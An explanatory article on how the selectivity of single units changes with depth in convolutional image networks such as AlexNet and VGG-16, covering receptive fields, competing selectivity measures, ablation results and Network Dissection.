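# How the selectivity of single units changes with depth in convolutional vision networks

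## What a unit is, and what it means for one to be selective

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, used mostly on images, that passes its input through a series of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. Since 2012 such networks have sorted photographs into hundreds of categories with good accuracy, and researchers have tried to find out how they do it. One popular approach is to take the units of a layer one at a time and ask which images make each of them respond. The usual answer is that units near the input respond cleanly to edges and curves, while units near the output respond to whole objects or to several unrelated things. This account conflates two claims, and different studies measure selectivity in quite different ways, though the account may well be right.

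### From photograph to activation maps

A colour photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, commonly 224 by 224 pixels with three values each. The first layer holds a set of filters, small grids of learned weights. The network lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. Then it shifts the filter by a fixed step, the stride, and repeats until it has covered the image. The results form an activation map, a grid whose values are high wherever the patch resembles the filter's pattern. A layer with 96 filters yields 96 maps, and each filter in the next layer runs over all 96 at once, so it can respond to a corner by combining a vertical edge with a horizontal one beside it. Between some layers a pooling step shrinks the maps, usually by keeping only the largest value in each small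 neighbourhood.

A unit is one channel of a convolutional layer, meaning one such filter with its map. Feucht and Bau (2024) note in *Neuron Interpretation* that some researchers call the whole filter a "neuron", while others use that word for a single position in the map. The first layer of AlexNet, a network from 2012, has 96 units if a unit is a filter and 290,400 if it is a position. A map also gives many values for one image, which must be reduced to one number to rank images. Taking the maximum favours a unit that responds strongly to something small, such as a lamp in a corner, while taking the average favours a unit that responds weakly over a large area, such as a whole carpet.

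The receptive field of a unit is the region of the input image that can affect its value at one position. It grows with depth because each filter reads a neighbourhood of values, each of which already summarises a neighbourhood below. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, give the simplest case: two stacked layers of 3×3 filters cover 5×5 pixels, and three cover 7×7. For a plain chain of layers, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive a general formula for the width of the field. It amounts to starting from a single pixel and adding a term at each layer:

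$$R_l = R_{l-1} + J_l\,(k_l-1), \qquad R_0 = 1$$

Here $R_l$ is the width of the receptive field after layer $l$, $k_l$ is the width of that layer's filters, and $J_l$ is the product of the strides of all the layers before it (1 for the first layer). Each stride therefore multiplies the width that every later layer adds. AlexNet's first filters are 11 pixels wide and move 4 pixels at a time, and the pooling step after them spans 3 values, so the field after pooling is 1 + 10 + 2×4 = 19 pixels wide. After the fifth convolutional layer and its pooling step, it is 195 pixels wide, which is most of the image.

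These widths are upper limits. Pixels at the centre of the field can reach the unit along many paths through the layers, but pixels at the rim have very few paths and so usually influence it less. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, the influence falls off from the centre roughly as a Gaussian. For $n$ layers without strides, the effective width grows only as $\sqrt{n}$, while the theoretical width grows as $n$. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) had already measured the difference by covering small squares of an image, one position at a time, and recording how much each covering changed a unit's response. In a network with AlexNet's architecture that they trained to recognise scenes, the measured width was about 18 pixels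 after the first pooling step, compared with a theoretical 19, and about 72 pixels after the last, compared with a theoretical 195.

Some of the familiar change in selectivity with depth therefore occurs because deeper units cover more of the image. A filter 11 pixels wide cannot detect a dog in an ordinary photograph, however it is trained. A deep unit can cover enough of the image to detect one, but its coverage does not determine whether it will respond only to dogs.

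### The networks that recur

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) introduced AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* and trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1000 categories. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, called conv1 to conv5, followed by three fully connected layers, fc6 to fc8. Every neuron in a fully connected layer receives input from the whole layer below and outputs a single value per image. VGG-16, which Simonyan and Zisserman published in 2014, has 13 convolutional layers in five blocks, all with 3×3 filters, and three fully connected layers. Researchers usually label its convolutional layers by block and position, from conv1_1 to conv5_3.

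InceptionV1 is the network that *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) calls GoogLeNet. It has 22 layers with learned weights. It starts with three ordinary convolutions (conv2d0 to conv2d2), followed by nine modules (mixed3a to mixed5b). Each module applies filters of widths 1, 3 and 5 in parallel and stacks the resulting maps. The first module outputs 256 channels and the last outputs 1,024.

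ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 are residual networks, a design from 2015, with 50 and 152 layers. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) describes ResNet-50 as a convolutional stem followed by four modules, each a chain of "bottleneck" layers with a skip connection that carries a layer's input around it. Software libraries often label the modules layer1 to layer4. ResNet-152 has the same structure but longer chains. Araujo and colleagues put the final theoretical receptive field at 212 pixels for VGG-16, 483 for ResNet-50 and 1,507 for ResNet-152, so in both ResNets it is wider than a standard input image. The fifth convolutional layer is the last in AlexNet but among the first in ResNet-152, so comparisons between networks often give depth as a fraction of the whole.

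### Two claims about depth

In the common picture, units at different depths detect different kinds of things. Early units detect simple things such as edges and colours, and late units detect complex things such as faces and cars. The picture also includes a claim about purity, which is that each early unit responds to one thing, whereas late units more often respond to a mixture.

The kind of thing units detect can change with depth while their purity stays the same, or the reverse. For example, a network's first layer could consist of edge detectors, each tuned to one orientation, and its last layer of dog-face detectors that stay at zero for everything else. The units in the two layers would detect completely different things but be equally pure. Evidence that late units respond to objects therefore doesn't show how cleanly they do so, though writers easily move from one claim to the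 other.

In real networks, too, what units respond to can change separately from how selective they are. When Zhou and colleagues asked paid online workers in 2014 to name what each unit responded to, the names shifted with depth from colours and simple elements towards objects and scenes, yet around 60% of the units in every layer passed the same test of agreement. In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) averaged the image patches that activated each unit most strongly in VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers. The average was sharp when the patches were alike and blurred otherwise. The paper shows examples of both from every convolutional layer, but because these examples were chosen, they cannot show how the proportions change with depth.

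Rafegas and colleagues also scored the units for selectivity to both colour and image category. Colour selectivity was concentrated in the shallow layers and category selectivity in the deep ones. So even within one network, which layers are more selective depends on the property being measured.

### What studies measure when they measure selectivity

Papers also differ in how they measure selectivity. At least four different quantities are called selectivity or used as a proxy for it.

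Agreement among top-activating images is the most intuitive measure of selectivity. A researcher collects the images that activate a unit most strongly, 60 of them in the study by Zhou and colleagues, and calculates the fraction that share a theme, which is the unit's precision. The theme can be anything a person can put into words, so the measure treats "horizontal lines" and "lamp" alike. This makes it fairer to early layers than most measures, but it ignores every image below the top 60.

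Matching a unit to a named concept requires images in which someone has outlined objects, parts, materials and other concepts. The researcher compares the region where the unit's activation is high with the outlined region of a lamp, for example, and scores their overlap by IoU (the shared area divided by the total area the two regions cover). This method misses a unit's selectivity for anything absent from the list of concepts, even if that selectivity is perfect.

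Preference for one output class uses the categories the network was trained to tell apart. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, average a unit's activation over each map and then over all images of each class, and compute

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max}-\mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max}+\mu_{-max}}$$

where $\mu_{max}$ is the mean for the class with the highest average and $\mu_{-max}$ the mean over all the other classes. As Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, explain, the index is 0 for a unit with the same average for every class and 1 for a unit that responds to a single class. Both papers admit that a unit with a little information about many classes gets a low score. For questions about depth there is a worse problem. Vertical edges turn up in photographs of nearly everything, so a flawless detector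 of vertical edges will score close to 0. An index like this can rise from layer to layer simply because the later units detect things that line up with the categories, and purity need not have changed.

The last of the four is how well a person can predict the unit's response. An experimenter shows someone a few images that activate the unit strongly and a few that do not, then presents two new images and asks which will activate it more. The score is the share of correct answers. A unit can score well even if its preference has no name, as long as people can recognise it. This task differs from asking whether people can see an object in a feature visualization, an image synthesised to activate the unit. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) asked volunteers that question about AlexNet in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes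 for only 4.3% of the units in conv5. An edge or a texture counted as a "no", even if people could have predicted the unit's response.

Different measures of selectivity can give conflicting results for the same unit. In the study by Gale and colleagues, volunteers saw dogs in the images synthesised for unit 183 in conv5, and the photograph that activated the unit most was of a flat-coated retriever. But the class with the highest average activation was "monitor".

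### A lamp detector, by one measure

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose 500 of 10,000 photographs contain a lamp. Of the 60 photographs that activate a unit most strongly, 45 contain a lamp. The unit's activation exceeds a moderate threshold for 150 of the 500 photographs with lamps and 1,900 of the 9,500 without.

Three fractions describe any such cut-off. Precision is the fraction of images above the cut-off that are lamps. The hit rate is the fraction of all lamps that are above it, and the false-alarm rate is the fraction of all non-lamps that are above it.

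| Cut-off | Lamps above | Non-lamps above | Precision | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 60 strongest images | 45 | 15 | 75% | 9% | 0.16% |
| Moderate activation | 150 | 1,900 | 7% | 30% | 20% |

A researcher who looks at the top 60 pictures finds that three-quarters show lamps, and may well label the unit a "lamp detector". It is also correct that, for the same unit, 70% of the lamp pictures still fall below the moderate cut-off and more than 90% of the pictures above it show something else.

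Gale and colleagues found a neuron in fc6, a fully connected layer of AlexNet, for which 59 of the 60 most strongly activating images are monarch butterflies, a precision of .98. But the dataset has 1,241 monarch photographs, so those 59 give a hit rate of about 5%, and the neuron's activation is exactly zero for 72 of the monarch photographs. They report that at the activation cut-off that best separates monarchs from other images, more than 99% of the images above the cut-off are not monarchs.

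That last figure is a share of the images that fire the neuron, not a false-alarm rate as defined above. The paper's own score for the separation, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, is .82. Since a hit rate cannot exceed 100%, at most 18% of the non-monarchs can lie above the line. Monarchs are only about one in 580 of the images tested, so even a modest fraction of the non-monarchs far outnumbers them. The neuron separates monarchs from other pictures much better than "99% false alarms" suggests, but it is far from the clean detector that a precision of .98 implies. Gale and colleagues conclude that such networks learn no object detectors in their hidden layers. The low hit rates among the strongest responses support this conclusion, but the 99% figure is so high largely because any one class is rare.

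### Mixed units and broad units

A unit is monosemantic if all its strong responses share one describable cause. A polysemantic unit responds strongly to two or more unrelated kinds of input, as one unit in InceptionV1 does to cats and cars. Neuroscientists call the related behaviour of brain cells mixed selectivity.

A unit can respond to many categories and still follow a single rule. If a unit fires for dogs, bears, rabbits and monkeys, "furry animal" covers all of them, and a person who had grasped the rule could predict the response to an otter. The class index can rate such a unit as less selective than a polysemantic unit, which responds to unrelated things. Suppose that a network distinguishes 1000 classes, and that the furry-animal unit averages 10 on each of 200 furry classes and 0 on the others. Then $\mu_{-max}$ is about 2 and the index is about .67. A polysemantic unit that averages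 10 on one breed of cat, 10 on one type of car, and 0 on everything else has a $\mu_{-max}$ of about .01 and an index above .99.

Whether the inputs that activate a unit are unrelated is also a judgement that depends on the observer. A unit that fires for bicycle wheels, Ferris wheels and sliced oranges looks polysemantic until someone notices that all three have a pattern of spokes. Some units recorded as polysemantic may respond to a single feature that no one has yet described, and there is no general way to rule this out.

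According to the superposition hypothesis, polysemantic units exist because a layer stores more features than it has units, with each feature represented as a direction in the space of the units' joint activations. With two units and three features, at most two of the directions can each align with a different unit's axis. The third must involve both units, so each unit responds to more than one feature. If the features rarely occur in the same image, they rarely interfere, so the network loses little by sharing units between them.

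Units can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, if a layer has two units and two features, and the features lie along the diagonals between the units' axes, both units are polysemantic even though there are enough units for each feature to have its own. A rise in the number of polysemantic units with depth could therefore come from more superposition in the later layers, or from features that lie at an angle to the units' axes.

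## Object detectors inside networks trained to recognise scenes

In 2014 Zhou and colleagues compared two networks that shared AlexNet's architecture and differed only in their training data. ImageNet-CNN learned ImageNet's 1000 object categories from 1.3 million images. Places-CNN learned 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom, art gallery and bookstore, from 2.4 million images in the Places dataset, which had no object labels. Any difference between the two networks at a given layer must therefore come from the training data and not from depth.

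To see where the networks diverge, the researchers ran about 200,000 images, roughly half from ImageNet and half scenes, through both and collected the 100 images with the highest average activation in each layer. After the second pooling step (pool2), ImageNet pictures made up 55% of the top 100 for ImageNet-CNN and 47% for Places-CNN. In fc7, near the output, the shares were 78% and 24%. The gap became marked from conv4 onwards.

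They also tested whether Places-CNN relies on objects. They took correctly classified photographs in which annotators had outlined the objects, and deleted the object whose loss lowered the score for the correct scene least. They repeated this until the network got the scene wrong. The objects left just before that point were the smallest set the network needed to classify the scene correctly. This set included the bed in 87% of bedrooms, a window in only 21% of bedrooms, and a bookcase in 96% of bookstores. The output therefore depends on certain objects, but this experiment cannot show whether any single unit responds to them.

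### How much of the picture activates a unit

To identify what a unit responds to, we need to know which part of the image activates it. The theoretical receptive field is larger than this region, so Zhou and colleagues measured the actual receptive field by covering parts of the image. For each unit, they took the images that activated it most strongly and made about 5,000 copies of each. Every copy had an 11-by-11 patch of random pixels in a different position, on a grid with 3-pixel steps. A large change in the unit's activation meant that the patch had covered something the activation depended on.

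This gives a map of important locations for each image. The thing a unit responds to can appear anywhere in a photograph, so the researchers shifted each map to put the point of strongest activation at the centre, and then averaged the maps. The width of the region that remained is the measured receptive field, in pixels:

| Layer | Theoretical width | Measured, Places-CNN | Measured, ImageNet-CNN |
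|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 |

From pool1 to pool5, the theoretical width of the units' receptive fields grows tenfold, but the measured width grows only fourfold. The later derivation by Luo and colleagues predicts a growing gap of this kind. Pool5 holds the 256 units of conv5 after pooling, and a typical one responds to a region about a third as wide as the image, or roughly a tenth of its area. A region of that size can contain a whole lamp or face, but often only part of a bed or building.

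The measured receptive fields of the two networks are almost the same width at every layer, so if one network has more object units than the other, larger receptive fields cannot be the reason. The method is limited because it uses only the images that activate a unit most. A unit that also responds weakly to something broader would show the same narrow field.

### What people saw in each layer

Zhou and colleagues then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to name what each unit responded to. A worker saw the 60 images that activated the unit most strongly, masked to show only the region that activated it. The worker typed a short description of their common theme, such as "car", "blue" or "vertical lines", marked every image that didn't fit, and assigned the theme to one of six levels: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces,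 object parts, objects, or scenes. To catch careless answers, the researchers added three images to which the unit had responded very negatively, and workers could not submit the task until they had marked these as misfits.

The analysis of themes by layer includes only units with a precision above 75%, meaning that at most 14 of a unit's 60 images did not fit its theme. In both networks, units in pool1 and pool2 were more often tuned to simple elements and colours, and units in conv4 and pool5 more often to objects and scenes.

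Training mattered as well as depth. ImageNet-CNN had more units that detected object parts, with a peak around conv4, and more that detected simple elements and colours. Places-CNN had more units that detected whole objects and scenes, although it was trained without object labels. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because many animals share parts such as legs and heads, so a network trained to classify animals can use those parts as building blocks, while a network trained to classify rooms can use furniture in the same way. If so, what units detect at a given depth depends on the classification task, and late units detect objects partly because of the labels used in training.

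There is much less evidence on purity. The share of units that cleared the 75% precision cut-off stayed at around 60% from pool1 to pool5, whereas one would expect it to fall if units became more mixed with depth. However, precision could still have declined among the units above the cut-off, or among those below it, without changing the share. For example, the passing units could have a precision of 95% in one layer and 78% in another.

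The workers' freedom to choose a theme also complicates comparisons between layers. Someone who writes "animal" will mark fewer misfits than someone who writes "dog" for the same 60 pictures, so a layer whose units suit broad descriptions could pass as often as a layer of narrow, clean detectors. The analysis of themes also excludes the roughly 40% of units that failed. Some of these may have been polysemantic, since a unit whose strongest images are half cats and half cars gets a precision of about 50%. Others may have responded to a single pattern that the worker could not describe. The study therefore shows clearly that the kind of theme changes with depth, but it does not establish whether the purity of units changes too.

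### Which objects emerge

Pool5 of Places-CNN has 15 units for buildings, 9 for people and 6 for lamps. Each lamp unit responds most strongly to a particular type of lamp, and the units for people differ in the scale of the figures they respond to or in what those figures are doing. ImageNet-CNN has 15 units for dogs in the same layer and several more for parts of dogs, which is consistent with the many animals among its training categories.

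To explain why only some objects have units that detect them, Zhou and colleagues used SUN, a database with 8,220 fully annotated images from the same 205 scene categories. They matched the workers' descriptions by hand to SUN's object names and counted the pool5 units for each object. The network may learn the objects it sees most often. The correlation between how often an object appears in SUN and how many units detect it was 0.54.

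The number of units that detected an object correlated more strongly with the object's usefulness for distinguishing scenes than with its frequency. For every scene category, the researchers used the annotations to find the object that best distinguished it from the others. The number of categories each object was best for had a correlation of 0.84 with its number of units. Walls are the most frequent object in SUN, but they have far fewer units than buildings or trees, presumably because a wall does little to distinguish one room from another. Both correlations come from a single trained network and one round of hand-matching, so their exact values deserve less weight than the gap between them.

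In the same layer, 115 of the 256 units did not detect objects. Zhou and colleagues could not tell whether these units reflect incomplete learning or a separate code based on textures or parts.

They also compared some units with the outlines in SUN, with uneven results. A bed unit had an overlap with the outlined beds (IoU) of 24.6% and an average precision of 81.1%. Average precision summarises precision over every cut-off from strict to loose, so a unit that misses most beds cannot score well. A wardrobe unit had an IoU of 4.2% and an average precision of 12.7%, and a fireplace unit had 5.3% and 22.9%. The 2014 data thus already indicated that units with convincing top images can be poor at finding the object in general.

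### The objection from misses and false alarms

In 2020 Gale and colleagues turned that warning into a general objection. They ran some 720,000 correctly classified images through an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, and scored 233 units in conv5 and nearly 5,000 in the fully connected layers fc6 and fc7. The scores were precision among the 60 images that activated a unit most strongly, the class selectivity index of Morcos and colleagues, and several measures from signal detection theory, which deals with hits and false alarms.

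Under the strictest criterion, every image of some class must activate the neuron more than any other image does. No unit or neuron met it. A graded version measures the fraction of the class's images that activate the neuron more than any image from outside the class does. The highest score in the three layers was 8%, for a neuron in fc7 that responds to monarch butterflies and has a precision of .97. A single unusual image from outside the class can greatly lower this score, but allowing 5% of outside images gave a similar pattern.

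The measures also gave different counts of selective neurons. In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 neurons had a class index above .9, but only 14 had a precision above .9. This is partly because the index can be high for several classes at once. One fc7 neuron scored .81 for both "maypole" and "chainsaw", but the most common class among the images that activated it most strongly was "orangutan", at 14%. The average index rose from .49 in conv5 to .84 in fc6, but the average for each neuron's second-best class rose about as much, from .46 to .82. This second increase contradicts the conclusion that neurons become devoted to one class with depth, which the first increase alone would suggest.

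The highest maximum informedness, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate at the best cut-off, was .91, for another monarch neuron. Gale and colleagues stress that for every unit and neuron, at least 96% of the images above this cut-off did not belong to the class. As with the monarch neuron in fc6, much of this comes from the rarity of each class. An average class had only about 720 images. For half of the images above the cut-off to belong to the class, even a neuron that detected all 720 would need a false-alarm rate below one in a thousand, which is a very demanding standard for a hidden unit.

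The AlexNet results are also hard to use against the 2014 study because Gale and colleagues calculated precision from ImageNet's class labels instead of themes chosen by people. The best unit in conv5 reached .77, barely above the 75% bar, whereas around 60% of units had cleared that bar in 2014 in networks with the same architecture. Much of the gap probably comes from who supplied the categories. A unit that responds to every dog would have high precision if a worker had typed "dog" as its theme, but low precision under labels that divide dogs into many breeds.

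The test in which volunteers saw objects in so few of the images synthesised for conv5 was also strict. Even in the output layer, where training makes each neuron stand for one category, at least 80% of the volunteers saw an object in the images for only 59.3% of the neurons. The test therefore missed about four in ten of the neurons that are category detectors by design.

The comparison with buses is fairer, because ImageNet's three bus classes can be pooled into one. Gale and colleagues examined units that an automated naming method had labelled "bus" in VGG-16, trained on a later version of Places with 365 categories, and in InceptionV1, trained on either Places or ImageNet. Their test set had 300 buses among 100,000 images. Of the 100 images that activated the best VGG-16 unit most strongly, 53 were labelled as buses and 47 were not, whereas a unit not selective for buses would have had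 none or one in its top 100. The best unit's average activation was 158 for buses and 15 for everything else. The other six VGG-16 units did worse. In the ImageNet-trained InceptionV1, the unit with the best "bus" score from the naming method had no buses among its top 100 images.

The objection is therefore partly right. These units carry information about objects, often a great deal, but naming a unit based on the images that activate it most strongly, or on its best overlap, can badly overstate how exclusively it responds to the named object.

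### What happens when a unit is removed

The measures so far describe what makes a unit respond. To test whether the network uses that response, researchers can set the unit's output to zero, without retraining, and see which answers get worse.

Morcos and colleagues reported that removing highly class-selective units reduced overall accuracy no more than removing other units. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) confirmed this but also found large losses in accuracy on individual categories. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of place, removing a conv5 unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall category by 50 points. For more than half of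 the units in conv5, removal reduced accuracy on at least one category by over 10 points.

The worst loss across 365 categories will look large partly by chance, so the researchers needed a baseline. They randomly rotated the layer's activations to get new directions, each a blend of many units, and removed these one at a time instead of the units. The worst losses were smaller, so information about particular categories was more concentrated in the units than in arbitrary mixtures of them.

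They also tested whether a unit's apparent concept predicts which category will lose the most accuracy. They trained a simple classifier on each unit's overlap scores with 1,198 visual concepts, using units from three copies of the network. For units in two further copies, the classifier predicted the most affected category correctly 38.7% of the time, compared with about 1 in 365 for a random guess. This result bears on the dispute more directly than the individual bed and waterfall examples because it links what units respond to with what they do across a whole layer.

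In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found that small groups of units supported each category in a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 kinds of scene. They measured how well the network could distinguish one scene from all the others, on a scale where guessing gives 50%. The intact network scored 81.4% for "ski resort". The four units in the last convolutional layer whose removal lowered this score most responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing the snow unit alone lowered the score by 9 to 10%, according to Feucht and Bau. Removing all four lowered it to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%. Accuracy over all scenes fell only slightly, from 53.3% to 52.6%.

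They then did the reverse, removing the other 492 units of the layer, and the score for ski resorts was still 77.7%. Over all 365 categories, removing the 20 most important units for a category left an average score of 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered the score by an average of 3.6%. They ranked the units on training images and measured the damage on separate images, so the results do not simply reflect units that happened to matter in the images used for ranking.

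Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units by how much removing them hurt accuracy, not by whether they matched a named concept. The experiment therefore shows that a few units carry most of the information about each scene, but gives less evidence about whether those units are object detectors. They also found that units among the four most important for many scenes matched a named concept better than units that mattered for one scene or none, which makes sense if trees and snow help to recognise many places. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly reports that some units are important for most classes, some for specific classes and some for none.

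Results from the same VGG-16 also support the 2014 finding about kinds of concept. Its last convolutional layer had units for 51 object classes, the most of any layer, while the number of object parts peaked two layers earlier.

### What "detector" can mean

Much of the disagreement is about what "detector" means. Gale and colleagues accept that the choice of standard is partly a matter of terminology. They propose a moderate standard in which, at some cut-off, a detector for an object should respond to most examples of it, and most of its responses should be to that object. None of the units they tested came close to meeting this standard.

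A unit that Bau and colleagues call an airplane detector shows how much this choice matters. The network was trained without airplane labels, though its scenes included airfields and hangars. When they tested the unit on ImageNet, a single cut-off separated the two airplane classes from the other 998 with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, the average of the share of airplanes above the cut-off and the share of other images below it. If the two error rates are equal, the unit responds to about 86% of airplanes and about 14% of everything else. A response therefore makes an airplane more likely, but because only two of the thousand classes are airplanes, around 99% of the images above the cut-off would show something else.

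It is better to judge a hidden unit by whether it provides useful evidence for a category than by whether it could identify the category alone. The next layer takes input from hundreds of units at once, so several weak signs of an airplane can combine into a reliable one. The removal experiments show that the network uses many of these units for the categories their names suggest.

However, a unit can prefer an object without any training to recognise it. In 2021, *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reported units selective for 39 of ImageNet's 1000 classes in networks with random weights, and scrambled versions of the pictures did not produce the same response. Calling a unit a learned detector therefore requires evidence that training produced the preference or that the network's answers depend on it.

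A network does not have to store objects in single units. In their 2018 experiments, Zhou and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet while switching off a random half of its conv5 units at each training step. Its accuracy was only 2% lower, but far fewer conv5 units matched a concept, and removing any one of them did much less harm to particular categories. Removing conv4 units, however, did more harm. The change in training had moved the specialised units to a shallower layer without changing the architecture.

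Removal experiments also do not settle the question of purity. In the 2018 study, one unit in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet responded to commercial signs on a white background, and removing it hurt classification of "ambulance", "tow truck" and "pop bottle". The images suggest that the unit responds to a single feature, lettering on white, which happens to help the network recognise three unrelated objects, but the list of damaged categories alone could make the unit seem polysemantic.

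## Network Dissection across the layers of AlexNet

Paying people to describe units is slow, and each worker decides how broad a description may be. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the free descriptions with a fixed rule that a computer can apply to any convolutional layer. The rule compares each unit with 1,197 named concepts, such as "red", "banded", "cat" and "mountain", in a large set of labelled images. The "bus" units that Gale and colleagues tested in 2020 were also named with this rule.

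### From activation maps to a score

The procedure starts by running every labelled image $x$ through the trained network and storing the activation map $A_k(x)$ of each unit $k$. For each unit, the researchers pool the values from all positions in all images and find the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of them exceed:

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

A unit that is active nearly everywhere gets a higher threshold than one that is rarely active, so every unit counts as "on" at the same share of positions. In AlexNet, a conv5 map has 13 × 13 positions, so a conv5 unit exceeds its threshold at slightly less than one position per image on average. A conv1 map has 55 × 55 positions, so a conv1 unit exceeds its threshold at about 15 positions per image on average.

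The maps are much coarser than the photographs. Neighbouring values in a conv5 map correspond to points 16 pixels apart in the image, while the labels follow the outlines of objects pixel by pixel. The next step therefore enlarges each map to the size of the labelled image by bilinear interpolation, which fills each gap with a weighted average of the nearest values. All pixels at which the enlarged map reaches $T_k$ form the unit's mask, $M_k(x)$. The pixels labelled with a concept $c$ form a second mask, $L_c(x)$. The score is the overlap of the two masks over the whole dataset:

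$$IoU_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The vertical bars stand for the number of pixels. Because the sums come before the division, a response in an image without the concept adds nothing to the numerator but makes the denominator larger. Such false alarms lower the score, as do misses. The sums leave out images that have no labels of the same type as $c$. For example, if nobody outlined object parts in a photograph, a unit's response there does not count against it as a detector of legs.

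Network Dissection labels each unit with the concept for which it has the highest IoU, and counts the unit as a detector if that IoU exceeds 0.04. A layer's score is its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector in the layer. If the six lamp units that workers identified in 2014 all matched "lamp", they would add only one to this number.

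### How much overlap a detector needs

Suppose the images contain a million pixels in total. A unit's mask covers 0.5% of them, or 5,000. If lamps cover 20,000 pixels and 2,000 of those lie inside the mask, the mask and lamps together cover 5,000 + 20,000 − 2,000 = 23,000 pixels. The IoU is 2,000 / 23,000, or about 0.087. This is more than twice the required score, so the unit counts as a lamp detector, even though 60% of its mask lies off the lamps and 90% of the lamp area lies outside its mask.

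IoU combines the precision and the hit rate from the earlier lamp example, with pixels in place of images. If $p$ is the precision and $h$ the hit rate,

$$IoU = \frac{1}{1/p + 1/h - 1}$$

Here $p$ is 40% and $h$ is 10%, which again gives 0.087. This measure is stricter than looking at the strongest images alone, since missing most lamps lowers a unit's score, but it still measures the unit at a single cut-off.

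With the same areas, an overlap of 962 pixels would exceed 0.04, so a unit could have 81% of its mask off the lamps and still count as a "lamp detector". However, a mask placed at random would overlap the lamps by only about 100 pixels and score 0.004. A unit that passes therefore overlaps lamps far more than chance would predict, even if most of what activates it is something else. The airplane unit in VGG-16 that Bau and colleagues described in 2020 had an IoU of 9.0%, almost the same as the unit in this example.

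The standard also gets harder to meet as the concept gets larger, because the mask always covers about 0.5% of the pixels. Every pixel in the dataset is labelled with one of eleven colours, so an average colour covers about 9% of the pixels. To reach an IoU of 0.04 with such a colour, about 74% of a unit's mask must lie on it, compared with 19% for the lamps. If a colour covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, even a unit whose mask lies entirely on that colour fails. This mainly penalises early layers, where most colour detectors are.

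In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer journal version of the study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues varied the share of positions above the threshold from 0.25% to 4%. At the looser settings, more conv5 units were labelled as colours or textures. One unit best matched paintings at 0.5% and another best matched horses, but both best matched "brown" once the threshold was loose enough. Both descriptions are accurate, since each unit responds most strongly to its object and more weakly to brown things in general. The researchers reasonably kept the tight setting because it brings out the more specific preference, but it also favours object names over colour names.

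### Colours and textures early, objects late

Bau and colleagues applied the method in 2017 to all five convolutional layers of two AlexNets, one trained on the 205 scene categories of Places and one on ImageNet's objects. In both networks, most unique detectors in conv1 and conv2 were for colours and textures, while conv5 had more detectors for objects and parts. The scene-trained network had more detectors for high-level concepts, as in 2014.

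Their paper plots these counts as bars without printing the numbers. The journal version gives exact numbers for something slightly different. For the scene-trained AlexNet, it counts the units for which people had written a description that other raters accepted as valid, and sorts them by type of description:

| Type of description | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
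| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| All units with a valid description | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Units in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |

Colours and textures account for 96% of the described units in conv1 and 18% in conv5, while objects and parts rise from 4% to 67%. The largest increase in objects and parts, from 17% to 49%, is between conv2 and conv3. People wrote these descriptions in their own words, so the shift does not depend on which of the 1,197 concepts were available.

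The number of unique detectors can differ greatly from these unit counts. Raters accepted colour descriptions for 36 units in conv1, but there are only eleven colour names, so conv1 can have at most eleven unique colour detectors. The 114 object units in conv5 can be matched to hundreds of object names.

The computed labels can also be misleading. *Network Dissection* (2017) shows some sample units with both a computed and a human label. One of these, a conv1 unit in the object-trained network, has the computed label "sky", which counts as an object, but people had described it as "blue". A filter 11 pixels wide cannot distinguish clear sky from a blue wall, so this unit is a colour detector despite its object label. Such cases make the early layers look more advanced than they are, and the difference between the kinds of concept that conv1 and conv5 detect is probably larger than the counts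 suggest.

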